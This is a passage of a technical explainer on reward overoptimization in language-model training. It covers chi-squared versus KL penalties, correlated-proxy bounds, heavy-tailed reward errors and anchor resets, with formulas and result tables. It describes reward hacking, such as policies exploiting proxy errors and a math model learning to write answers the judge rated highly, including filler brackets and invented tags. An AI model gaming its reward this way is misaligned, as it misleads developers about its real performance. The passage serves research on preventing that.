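Here ε² is the average squared error on the anchor's own answers, and collecting more comparisons reduces it. C is the coverage coefficient, the average density ratio under the trained policy, which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. It determines how much the reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. If the penalty is β·C, it grows faster than the possible error, so the error minus the penalty is at most ε²/(4β), however far the policy moves.

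A KL penalty can't guarantee this, because policies with the same KL divergence can have very different values of C. The quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of the anchor's answers and the policy that produces a one-in-a-million event 38% of the time both have a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, but C is 100 for the quantilizer and about 144,000 for the other policy. The reward model's typical error can therefore grow by a factor of 10 under the quantilizer and 380 under the other policy.

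Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method with a small change to direct preference optimization (DPO). Instead of DPO's implied reward, β·log ρ, their method, χPO, uses

β·(ρ + log ρ)

and limits how large the difference within a pair can become. The added ρ comes from a chi-squared penalty. The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation requires.

The guarantee compares the trained policy π̂ with any other policy π′. With high probability, and with β tuned for π′,

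J(π′) − J(π̂) ≲ V·exp(2R)·√(C(π′)·log(|Π|/δ)/n)

J is average true reward, n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. R is the range of the true reward, and V is a limit on the implied rewards. The bound depends on how well the anchor covers π′, not every policy that training might consider. Given enough data, the trained policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy the anchor covers well, including the anchor itself, for which C is 1. Known guarantees for DPO and similar KL methods need good coverage of all the candidate policies, because the KL penalty may not stop training from choosing a badly covered one whose reward is overestimated.

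Huang and colleagues illustrate the failure with an example that depends on n, the number of comparisons. At n = 1,000, the anchor gives a decent answer half the time, each of two rare answers once in 2,000 times, and a worthless answer otherwise. The decent answer is worth 0.5, one rare answer is worth 1, and the other is worth nothing, but the learner doesn't know which rare answer is which. With 14% probability, neither appears in the comparisons, and the reward model may then rate the wrong one higher. If it does, a KL-penalized policy with β = 0.05 gives that rare answer 96% of the time, while χPO's optimum gives it 0.5% of the time. A larger β helps the KL policy, but even at the best β, about 0.145, its average reward is 0.03 below that of the decent answer, compared with 0.003 for χPO. Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate case in which DPO fails at every β.

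The difference arises because χPO's density ratios grow roughly in proportion to R/β, while those under a KL penalty can grow exponentially with that ratio. With the chatbot's original answers at β = 1, the combined penalty reduces the exploit's share from 25% to about 3% and raises average true reward from 1.23 to 1.47. A KL penalty at its best β does almost as well, at 1.44, but developers can't reliably find that β because they can't observe true reward.

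The experiments show a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues trained a language model with one billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with baseline summaries. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
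| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, β = 0.05 with one pass, the methods were indistinguishable. χPO was much less sensitive to a poor choice of β or too much training, although its score also fell after four passes at β = 0.05. χPO's policies also stayed closer to the anchor in KL, so some of this robustness reflects a stronger penalty at the same β.

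The guarantee can be loose for language models. It treats a whole answer as one action, and density ratios multiply across tokens, so C can be extremely large even for a policy that changes long answers only slightly at each token. The factor exp(2R) is also large, at about 22,000 when rewards range from 0 to 5. The proof also assumes that each answer has a score and that these scores determine how often people prefer one answer to another. If preferences can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer a guarantee of this kind.

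The "true reward" in the theorem is the score that explains the raters' choices. Chi-squared regularization protects against errors from having too few comparisons. If the raters consistently prefer confident answers with invented citations, that preference is part of that reward, and more data will only teach it to the model more accurately.

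## Does staying close to the anchor prevent reward hacking?

Developers often hope that staying near the anchor will limit the damage from a systematically wrong proxy reward. Whether it does depends on the kind of errors in the proxy and on how developers measure distance from the anchor.

### The overoptimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its anchor. Human ratings at every point would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labeled by the gold model. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results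 with the gold model.

The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets how fast true reward rises at first, and b sets how soon the proxy's errors overtake the gains. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. If the formulas continue to hold well past the peak in true reward, best-of-n will have lost all its gains when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning when it reaches about 7.4 times.

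Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy were true reward plus independent noise, both with bell-shaped distributions and equal variance, only half of any gain in proxy reward would be real, but true reward would never fall. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length when extra length no longer helps.

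In a separate test with several KL penalty strengths, a stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the anchor, much as stopping the run early would have. At a given distance from the anchor, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm also kept each update close to a recent copy of the policy, which seemed to reduce overoptimization more than the explicit penalty did, and they couldn't explain why.

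Developers also can't assume that a KL limit that is safe for one method is safe for another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Some changes to a policy increase its divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward.

Methods without a separate reward model show the same curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula fit well. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fit about equally well, so it's unclear from these data which is right. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

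### How much optimization the data support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a formula in which the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

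In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and the best choice of t gives

gain ≤ σ·√(2K)

A policy 8 nats from its anchor can therefore gain at most four standard deviations, even with a perfect reward model. The data imposes a limit of similar form. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others. If N of those answers suit the prompt, the policy can at best pick the top one, and the maximum of N draws from a bell curve grows only as σ·√(2 log N).

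Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Doubling that number would then justify increasing the budget by only about 0.7 nats.

They tested the data side of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and Qwen proxies of three sizes. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, barely more than plain log M (99.0%) but far more than √M (80%). Its advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. Under this formula, the best possible gain grows very slowly with data. In the simplest form, it rises by about 40% when the number of comparisons grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000.

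The theory explains why gains level off but not why true reward falls. Its ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons. With such a proxy, a policy's expected true reward always equals its expected proxy reward, so extra KL budget doesn't help but does no harm. True reward falls only if the proxy has systematic errors. The formula therefore estimates the KL distance beyond which more optimization isn't worthwhile, but with a flawed proxy, true reward may start to fall before that point.

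### When a proxy is good only near the anchor

Designers usually choose a proxy that tracks their goal in the typical behavior they imagine. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. A traffic planner might reward average speed because, among ordinary drivers, faster traffic means shorter commutes. In a simulator, cars trained on that reward learned to block a highway on-ramp, which sped up traffic on the highway but left the cars behind them on the ramp waiting indefinitely.

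Under the definition, a reward is an r-correlated proxy if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the anchor visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the anchor.

This definition excludes rewards that were poor from the start, and it gives a clear threshold. But the threshold is based on average true reward. In the four-answer example, training at β = 2 makes the exploit about six times as common but slightly raises that average, so it doesn't count as hacking, although a developer might well object to it.

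Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the anchor:

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r)·[ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

- ΔV is the gain in average true reward over the anchor, and ΔU is the gain in average proxy reward, which developers can measure.
- σ_V and σ_U are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the anchor, so the bound doesn't depend on their units.
- χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. It is large if the policy often reaches situations that are rare under the anchor.
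- 1 − r² is the share of the proxy's variance that true reward doesn't account for. At r = 1 it is zero and distance from the anchor costs nothing.

We can prove this by rescaling both rewards to have mean zero and variance one under the anchor. The remainder, which is the proxy reward minus r times the true reward, then has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving a distance χ² from the anchor can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Any further rise in proxy reward must come with a rise in true reward.

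The bound's condition is hard to meet when the proxy is weak. The same inequality limits the proxy gain at distance χ² to √χ² standard deviations. To guarantee an improvement, a policy has to achieve more than 44% of that maximum if r is 0.9, and more than 87% if r is 0.5.

In the four-answer example, r is 0.61. Training at β = 1 gains 1.72 standard deviations of proxy reward at a χ² of 5.8, so the bound allows a loss of up to 0.31 standard deviations of true reward. The actual loss is 0.29. A policy that replaced every plain answer with a careful one, leaving the exploit at 1%, would gain 1.19 standard deviations of true reward, but the bound would guarantee only 0.03. The guarantee is this small because the developer sees only the proxy, and another true reward with the same correlation to it could have made the careful answers nearly worthless.

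A policy that copies the anchor exactly scores zero on the right-hand side of the bound, so the policy that maximizes the right-hand side scores at least zero and can't do worse than the anchor. But it may not do better. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where better policies exist but the bound is never positive. The guarantee also requires that the developer know r and that the policy never reach a situation the anchor never reaches.

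A reward model's accuracy on the anchor's behavior gives an estimate of r, the correlation between proxy and true reward. If the model's mean squared error there is 10% of the variance of true reward, r is at least 0.9. But far from the anchor, even tiny differences in r matter. Making a one-in-a-million event happen in 10% of answers requires a χ² divergence from the anchor of about 10,000. At that distance, a proxy with r = 0.99995 can mislead by a full standard deviation, while one with r = 1 can't mislead. A developer who grades a few thousand of the anchor's answers can't tell these two proxies apart if they differ only on the rare event.

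### Limiting where a policy goes

Most KL penalties compare only what two policies do in the same state. The bound also compares how often they reach each state, and this added comparison mattered most in a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes.

The policy there sets insulin doses. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step is almost identical to the anchor when compared dose by dose. But the small shortfalls add up, and the patient's glucose typically ends far outside the healthy range. This rarely happens under the anchor, so an occupancy limit treats it as a large change.

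Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on action probabilities is guaranteed to prevent reward hacking in general, whichever standard divergence it uses and however developers scale it. Their construction has a good state and a bad state that the policy can never leave. Suppose the anchor takes the action that leads to the bad state on 1% of steps, and a new policy takes it on 2%. The new policy is 0.004 nats from the anchor at each step, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of discounted time spent in the good state falls from about a half to a third. If both probabilities are ten times smaller and the horizon is ten times longer, the divergence per step is ten times smaller but the loss is about the same.

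For a chatbot that gives single answers, the two kinds of limit are equivalent, because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives. For KL, they are equivalent even if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the limits to differ once models hold long conversations or use tools, because a model's actions then affect the situations it faces next.

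Occupancy measures are too large to compute directly in realistic tasks, so the ORPO method trains a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the density ratio, and training subtracts a penalty based on that estimate from the proxy reward.

The table gives median true reward over five runs in four of their environments. The pandemic policy sets lockdown rules and is trained on a proxy reward that ignores political costs. The language model has 1.4 billion parameters. Its proxy reward comes from a 70-million-parameter reward model, and its true reward comes from an eight-billion-parameter one.

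| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions |
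| Chi-squared on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions |
| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Every kind of penalty prevented the collapse that followed from optimizing the proxy without one. On glucose control, though, neither action penalty improved on the anchor. Nearly all the improvement there came from switching from action penalties to occupancy penalties, and changing KL to chi-squared added little.

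In language-model training, the gap between 16.81 and 16.94 is small, but the KL runs were less reliable than the chi-squared runs. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' answers with the anchor's, all five chi-squared models won at least 52% of the comparisons, while one KL model won only 12%.

These results overstate how well every method would work in practice, because the researchers used true reward to pick the best penalty strength for each row, while a developer would have to guess the strength. Staying close to the anchor also limited how much true reward the policies earned. On the pandemic task, training on true reward reached −2.65, and no anchored policy came near that.

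### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the same definition but train the policy against the least favorable reward that fits it. Among all true rewards whose correlation with the proxy is r, the worst one for a given policy yields a gain of

r·u − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − u²)

where u is the proxy gain in standard deviations, ΔU/σ_U. Since this is the exact worst case, it is never weaker than the earlier bound. Subtracting u² takes account of the fact that part of the policy's distance from the anchor went into raising the proxy itself. For the four-answer policy at β = 1, the formula gives a loss of 0.29 standard deviations, which is exactly the actual loss.

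Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO's second network had received too little training to estimate density ratios well. On the traffic task, policies still visited situations that the anchor never visited, where the guarantee doesn't apply. On the pandemic task, ORPO ended 1.04 standard deviations below the anchor in true reward. Training the second network more brought ORPO to 1.18 above the anchor, close to the 1.25 that worst-case training achieved.

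Worst-case training can lower true reward when the proxy is better than feared. In the language-model task, it improved the worst case from −1.84 to −0.10 but cut the gain in true reward from 8.30 to 5.38. It also needs a value for r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the best one.

### When a few errors are enormous

The correlation between the proxy and true rewards exists only if both have finite variance. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what a KL penalty does if a few answers get absurdly high scores. It treats the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and studies heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential. Stock returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

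Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the anchor, so it exceeds 10,000 once in a hundred million answers. A policy that raises this frequency to once in a thousand answers increases the average reward by about 20, yet diverges from the anchor by only 0.0105 nats. A policy that instead produces rewards above a million once in ten thousand answers increases the average by about 200 and diverges even less, by 0.0017 nats.

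The general proof follows the same pattern. Giving the rewards above t a total probability of c/t adds roughly c or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of how rare those rewards were under the anchor. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. A policy can therefore get unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from its anchor, and no value of β is large enough to prevent this. Measuring KL between occupancy measures instead doesn't help. The chi-squared divergence is much larger, about 100 in the first example and 10,000 in the second.

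Such a policy behaves like the anchor nearly all the time, so average true reward hardly changes if true reward has light tails. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, it need not count as hacking, since the optimization may leave true reward level with the anchor's. Average true reward could still fall sharply if the rare answers did enormous harm.

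Choosing answers by a score threshold, as a quantilizer does, has a related weakness. If errors in the score are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a much lighter tail, then raising the threshold eventually brings the chosen answers back to average quality, because almost all of them pass the threshold due to an error.

Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are independent of true reward. The KL-penalized optimum weights each answer by exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β)·exp(X/β), where V is its true reward and X its error. When the errors are independent, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of V, so training raises true reward exactly as if the proxy were perfect. Kwa and colleagues conclude that true reward can grow without limit as β falls. This requires an optimum to exist at every β, but some distributions that meet their definition of light-tailed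 have tails too heavy for that.

The researchers examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 answers from a Llama chatbot looked roughly bell-shaped, as did the scores of a smaller Pythia model on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores but found little worth exploiting. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would add less than 0.03 to the average reward while increasing the KL divergence from the anchor by over 13 nats.

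This is good evidence about two fairly small models under a limited search. More than 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences were possible, so a stronger optimizer might find scores that this one missed. Light-tailed rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. It is also doubtful that the errors are independent of true reward, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They think dependence probably explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, since the answers that a proxy overrates most may tend to be bad ones.

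Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but the cap can create an error. For example, a trading agent whose reward is capped for both gains and losses has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one that already reaches the cap.

### What distance from the anchor can guarantee

A policy's gain in true reward equals its gain in proxy reward minus the rise in the proxy's average error. Staying close to the anchor helps to the extent that it limits that rise. The table shows how much the average error can rise under each kind of limit on distance from the anchor, and what must be true of the errors under the anchor. The last column applies the limits to the quantilizer that samples from the anchor's top 1%, assuming bell-shaped errors with standard deviation σ.

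| Limit | Assumption about errors | Largest rise in average error | Top-1% policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most C | Finite average | About C times the average overrating | 40σ |
| Chi-squared at most χ² | Finite variance | σ·√χ² | 9.9σ |
| KL at most K nats | Bell-shaped tails | σ·√(2K) | 3.0σ |

If the top 1% consisted entirely of the answers with the largest errors, the average error would rise by 2.7σ. The KL limit is therefore nearly exact when errors are bell-shaped, and the other two are very loose. When errors are heavy-tailed, the KL limit allows a rise of any size, but a cap on the density ratio still limits the rise if the average error is finite. A developer therefore needs a stricter measure of distance than KL unless they are confident that the errors aren't heavy-tailed. In tasks with many steps, all three limits have to apply to occupancy measures.

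None of these assumptions is easy to check, because the outcome depends on rare errors. But one guarantee holds without any assumption about the proxy: if true reward always lies between 0 and 1, a policy within K nats of the anchor can't score more than √(K/2) below it. At 0.01 nats, that limits the loss to 0.07. At 2 nats the limit is 1, which rules out nothing, and the best-of-n policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments reached 10 nats.

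## Does an anchor that moves during training still constrain the policy?

A fixed anchor can hold back learning in a long training run, so many developers let the anchor follow the policy. A moving anchor can still keep training stable, but it doesn't by itself limit how far the policy can drift from the one the developers originally trusted.

### Small steps and large changes

A trust region limits how far each update can move the policy from its previous version. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, approximates this by giving no further credit for raising a token's probability past, say, 1.2 times its previous value. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) builds the limit into the KL penalty. In large training runs, separate machines generate answers with a copy of the policy that is a few updates old. Zhang penalizes distance from that copy, so training needs no other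 reference model.

With reference resets, the anchor stays fixed for a number of updates, perhaps 200, and then a copy of the current policy replaces it. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) used resets in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* to train models to reason more briefly. When training rewards brevity, a policy that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. The resets were meant to let it change gradually.

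Gradual changes can still add up to a large one. Suppose the starting policy does something disastrous once in a million answers, and each update may move the policy 0.01 nats from the previous version. About two dozen updates are enough to make the disaster nearly certain. The steps add up to only about a quarter of a nat, but the final policy is 13.8 nats from the starting one, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. A developer who monitors only the distance per update would see nothing unusual. (A cap on the density ratio also loosens with repetition, as it does for an agent that quantilizes every day.)

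### What several rounds add up to

Suppose training reaches the exact optimum in each round before the reset. Round j starts from the result of the previous round, so

π_j(y) ∝ π_{j−1}(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Substituting the same formula for π_{j−1}, and so on back to the original anchor π₀, gives

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(k·r(y)/β)

If each round optimizes the same reward fully and the anchor is then reset to the resulting policy, k rounds with a penalty of β end at the same policy as one round from the original anchor with a penalty of β/k. For example, five rounds at β = 0.5 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.1.

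The table applies this to the chatbot's four answers at β = 2. The exploit has a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of 0.

| Rounds at β = 2 | Equivalent single β | Exploit | Nats from latest anchor | Nats from original anchor | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1% | | 0 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 2 | 6% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 0.22 | 0.68 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 63% | 0.34 | 2.35 | 0.64 |
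| 4 | 0.5 | 90% | 0.18 | 3.83 | 0.19 |

The policy's distance from the latest anchor never exceeds 0.34 nats, and it falls in the last round, when the policy has almost stopped changing.

The fourth answer stays at zero probability however many rounds follow, because no reset can add an answer to the original support. Repeated exact rounds also preserve the anchor's odds between equally rewarded answers, as *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves for honest answers and exploits. The anchor's other effects fade, and in the limit the policy gives only the top-scoring answers within the support. For a language model, the support includes practically every string.

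Fixing both β and the number of rounds, k, in advance still limits the total change. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than exp(k/β) times as likely as it was originally. But developers often reset the anchor whenever progress stalls, so k is not fixed in advance.

### Why a fixed anchor can stall

Resetting the anchor and lowering β can give different results in practice, even when they have the same final optimum. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows why. It constructs a task where the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, yet REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√ε to get within ε of the maximum reward. Early in training, average reward rises, but the best answer becomes so rare that the policy receives almost no signal to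 give it more often.

A fixed anchor doesn't prevent this. For the policy to get within ε of the maximum, β has to be about as small as ε, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after the best answer's probability has fallen nearly to zero. With resets, β can stay large, so each round is short and easy, and the improvements accumulate. If training solves every round accurately enough, then for most prompts the policy gives a best answer at least half as often as the starting model did, throughout training. On the constructed task, the number of steps grows roughly as 1/ε³ instead of exponentially.

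The theorem assumes the reward is correct. If the top-scoring answer is an exploit, resets preserve the exploit's probability and help training reach it efficiently.

### Higher true reward from the same target

In some experiments, however, resetting the anchor has raised true reward as well as proxy reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true reward. They reset the anchor every 200 updates. The table shows how often the trained model's summary scored higher than a reference summary under the gold model.

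| Model | Fixed anchor | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The smaller Pythia model didn't catch up at any fixed β the researchers tried. In one comparison, they ran resets at β = 0.3 alongside a fixed anchor at β = 0.06, which should have the same optimum after five rounds. Around that point the proxy rewards were similar, as the formula predicts, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. They also kept the original anchor and lowered β each round, to β/2 in the second, β/3 in the third and so on, so that every round had the same theoretical target as with resets. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets.

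Their explanation is that resets lead training to flat regions of the reward, where small changes to the network's weights hardly affect the score. Similar answers should usually have similar true rewards. If the proxy scores two nearly identical answers very differently, at least one of the scores is probably wrong, and a policy perched on such a spike is exploiting an error. Ackermann and colleagues make this precise. Suppose true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between answers. Let P be the probability that two of the policy's answers lie within δ of each other while their proxy scores differ by more than K, where K is greater than L·δ. The reward model's loss on the policy's answers then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

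2·(σ(K) − σ(L·δ))²·P

where σ is the function that turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred.

In the summarization runs, the gradient (the direction and size of the next update) grew just after each reset and shrank once the reward leveled off. As it shrank, random changes to the weights lowered the reward less, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own answers. Longer rounds gave better results, which fits this account. The researchers think the schedule fell short because it didn't hold the policy near the good region it had found in the previous round.

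The equivalence between k rounds and β/k holds for reverse KL. But Ackermann and colleagues put the KL penalty in the loss, as GRPO does, and Shah and colleagues showed that this gives the gradient of forward KL, token by token. The runs may therefore have had different targets, which could explain part of the gap.

### Penalizing the gradient directly

If flatness is what helps, a developer can train for it without any anchor. Ackermann and colleagues' method, gradient regularization, maximizes

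E[r] − γ·‖∇J‖²

where J is the average proxy reward and ‖∇J‖ is the size of its gradient. To estimate the effect of the penalty, training computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the weights so that the gradient shrinks. This raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one setup, where generating the answers took over seven seconds.

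The researchers compared the methods on general instructions (AlpacaFarm) and school mathematics. For general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano judged the answers against reference answers. For mathematics, a small language model scored the answers during training, but the figures given here are true accuracy rather than that model's scores.

| Task and model size | No penalty | KL, fixed anchor | KL with resets | Gradient regularization |
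|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | not tested | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | not tested | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the larger mathematics model's score fell from 37.5% to 1.9% as it learned to write answers the judge rated highly, while a smaller model filled its answers with brackets and invented tags. Gradient regularization did best throughout, although the researchers didn't tune any of the penalties for mathematics. Resets did no better than an ordinary KL penalty on two of the three instruction models, so their large advantage in summarization may not carry over to other tasks.

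The theory assumes continuous actions with a meaningful distance between them, which text lacks. It also covers only sharp errors. If a reward model gives a high score to every confident answer with citations, even when the citations don't exist, the error forms a broad plateau. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then favor the wrong answers, and that a small gradient would be a misleading sign of safety. Unlike a fixed anchor, gradient regularization doesn't limit how common those answers may become.

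### Prolonged training with resets

Resets became well known through ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project that trained a small reasoning model for much longer than usual. Its successor, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instructions whose answers a program could check. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours over eight consecutive runs. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the researchers usually replaced the anchor with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimizer's memory of past updates.

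They report that without resets, the KL term comes to dominate the loss, so updates shrink and learning stalls. When they extended the first run without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. Validation scores improved again after a reset with no other changes to the settings. Over the whole project, scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on code and 54.8% on logic puzzles, though on the easier puzzles the model mainly had to learn the required answer format.

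These runs don't show how much of the benefit came from moving the anchor, because every reset also cleared the optimizer, and later runs also changed the data, the reward or the length limit. The anchor was also very weak from the start. With β = 0.0001 and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula allows an answer to become up to exp(10,000) times as likely in a single round. The penalty may have stabilized training, but it offered almost no protection, so resetting the anchor removed very little.

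*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares the ProRL model with the model it was trained from by giving both many attempts at each problem. On one set of graph-coloring puzzles, the ProRL model always succeeded on its first attempt, while the original did so 14% of the time. But the original also solved every puzzle when it had 64 attempts, so training had made an existing ability reliable. The paper also lists tasks where the ProRL model solved fewer problems than the original when both had many attempts. On two of them, the puzzle sets ARC-1D (4% against 1%) and BoxNet (9.7% against 2.4%), the ProRL model was still ahead on the first attempt, so a benchmark that counts only first attempts would miss the loss.

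### When a recent checkpoint is a poor anchor

A recent copy of the policy can fail as an anchor even if it is the best version so far. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics until its validation score peaked, then continued training with a KL penalty toward the peak version. At β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At β = 1, the score stopped falling but didn't rise. Anchoring to the original pretrained model worked even worse.

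The decline came from the model settling on a few ways of solving problems that worked on the training set and failed elsewhere. This wasn't ordinary reward hacking, because the reward reliably checked the final answer. As the researchers raised β, reverse KL fell steeply but forward KL stayed much higher, a sign that the policy was still dropping some of the anchor's methods. Another estimator of the penalty gave similar results, so GRPO's gradient problem is unlikely to be the cause.

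Their remedy, ARMOR, adds a correct answer sampled from the anchor to every group of answers the model learns from, and optimizes a mixture of the policy and the anchor instead of the policy alone. The seven-billion-parameter model then improved for another 200 steps. Its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, which the researchers hadn't used to choose the checkpoint, rose from 15.2% to 18.1%. Resetting the anchor every 80 to 160 steps worked better than leaving it fixed.

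The timing of a reset mattered too. ARMOR could recover from a checkpoint taken after the decline, but it peaked lower than when it started from the best checkpoint. After a late reset, the penalty keeps the policy close to one that has already lost some of its methods. The same applies to safety. If a policy has stopped expressing uncertainty by the time of the reset, the new anchor penalizes it for starting again.

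### Combining a moving anchor with a fixed one

Moving the anchor makes the most sense when the reward stays reliable as the policy changes, either because a program checks the answers or because people rate fresh ones before each reset. If the reward model never changes, each reset lets the policy move further from the answers the reward model was trained on. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning failures, describes runs where reward rose steadily while scores on held-out problems fell, typically between steps 100 and 300. The guide recommends keeping the anchor fixed and raising β or stopping earlier if the anchor is meant to preserve the original model's abilities. It suggests a minimum β of 0.001, ten times the value in *Scaling Up RL*.

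A developer can also use both kinds of anchor at once. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) penalizes image models for moving away from a moving reference, and adds a the penalty for moving away from the initial model because drift makes reward hacking more likely. A strong penalty for leaving the initial model slows learning, so the method varies that penalty's strength with the reward.

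In the idealized case, the two penalties do separate jobs. Let β₁ be the penalty toward the latest anchor and β₀ the penalty toward the original. The optimum of each round is

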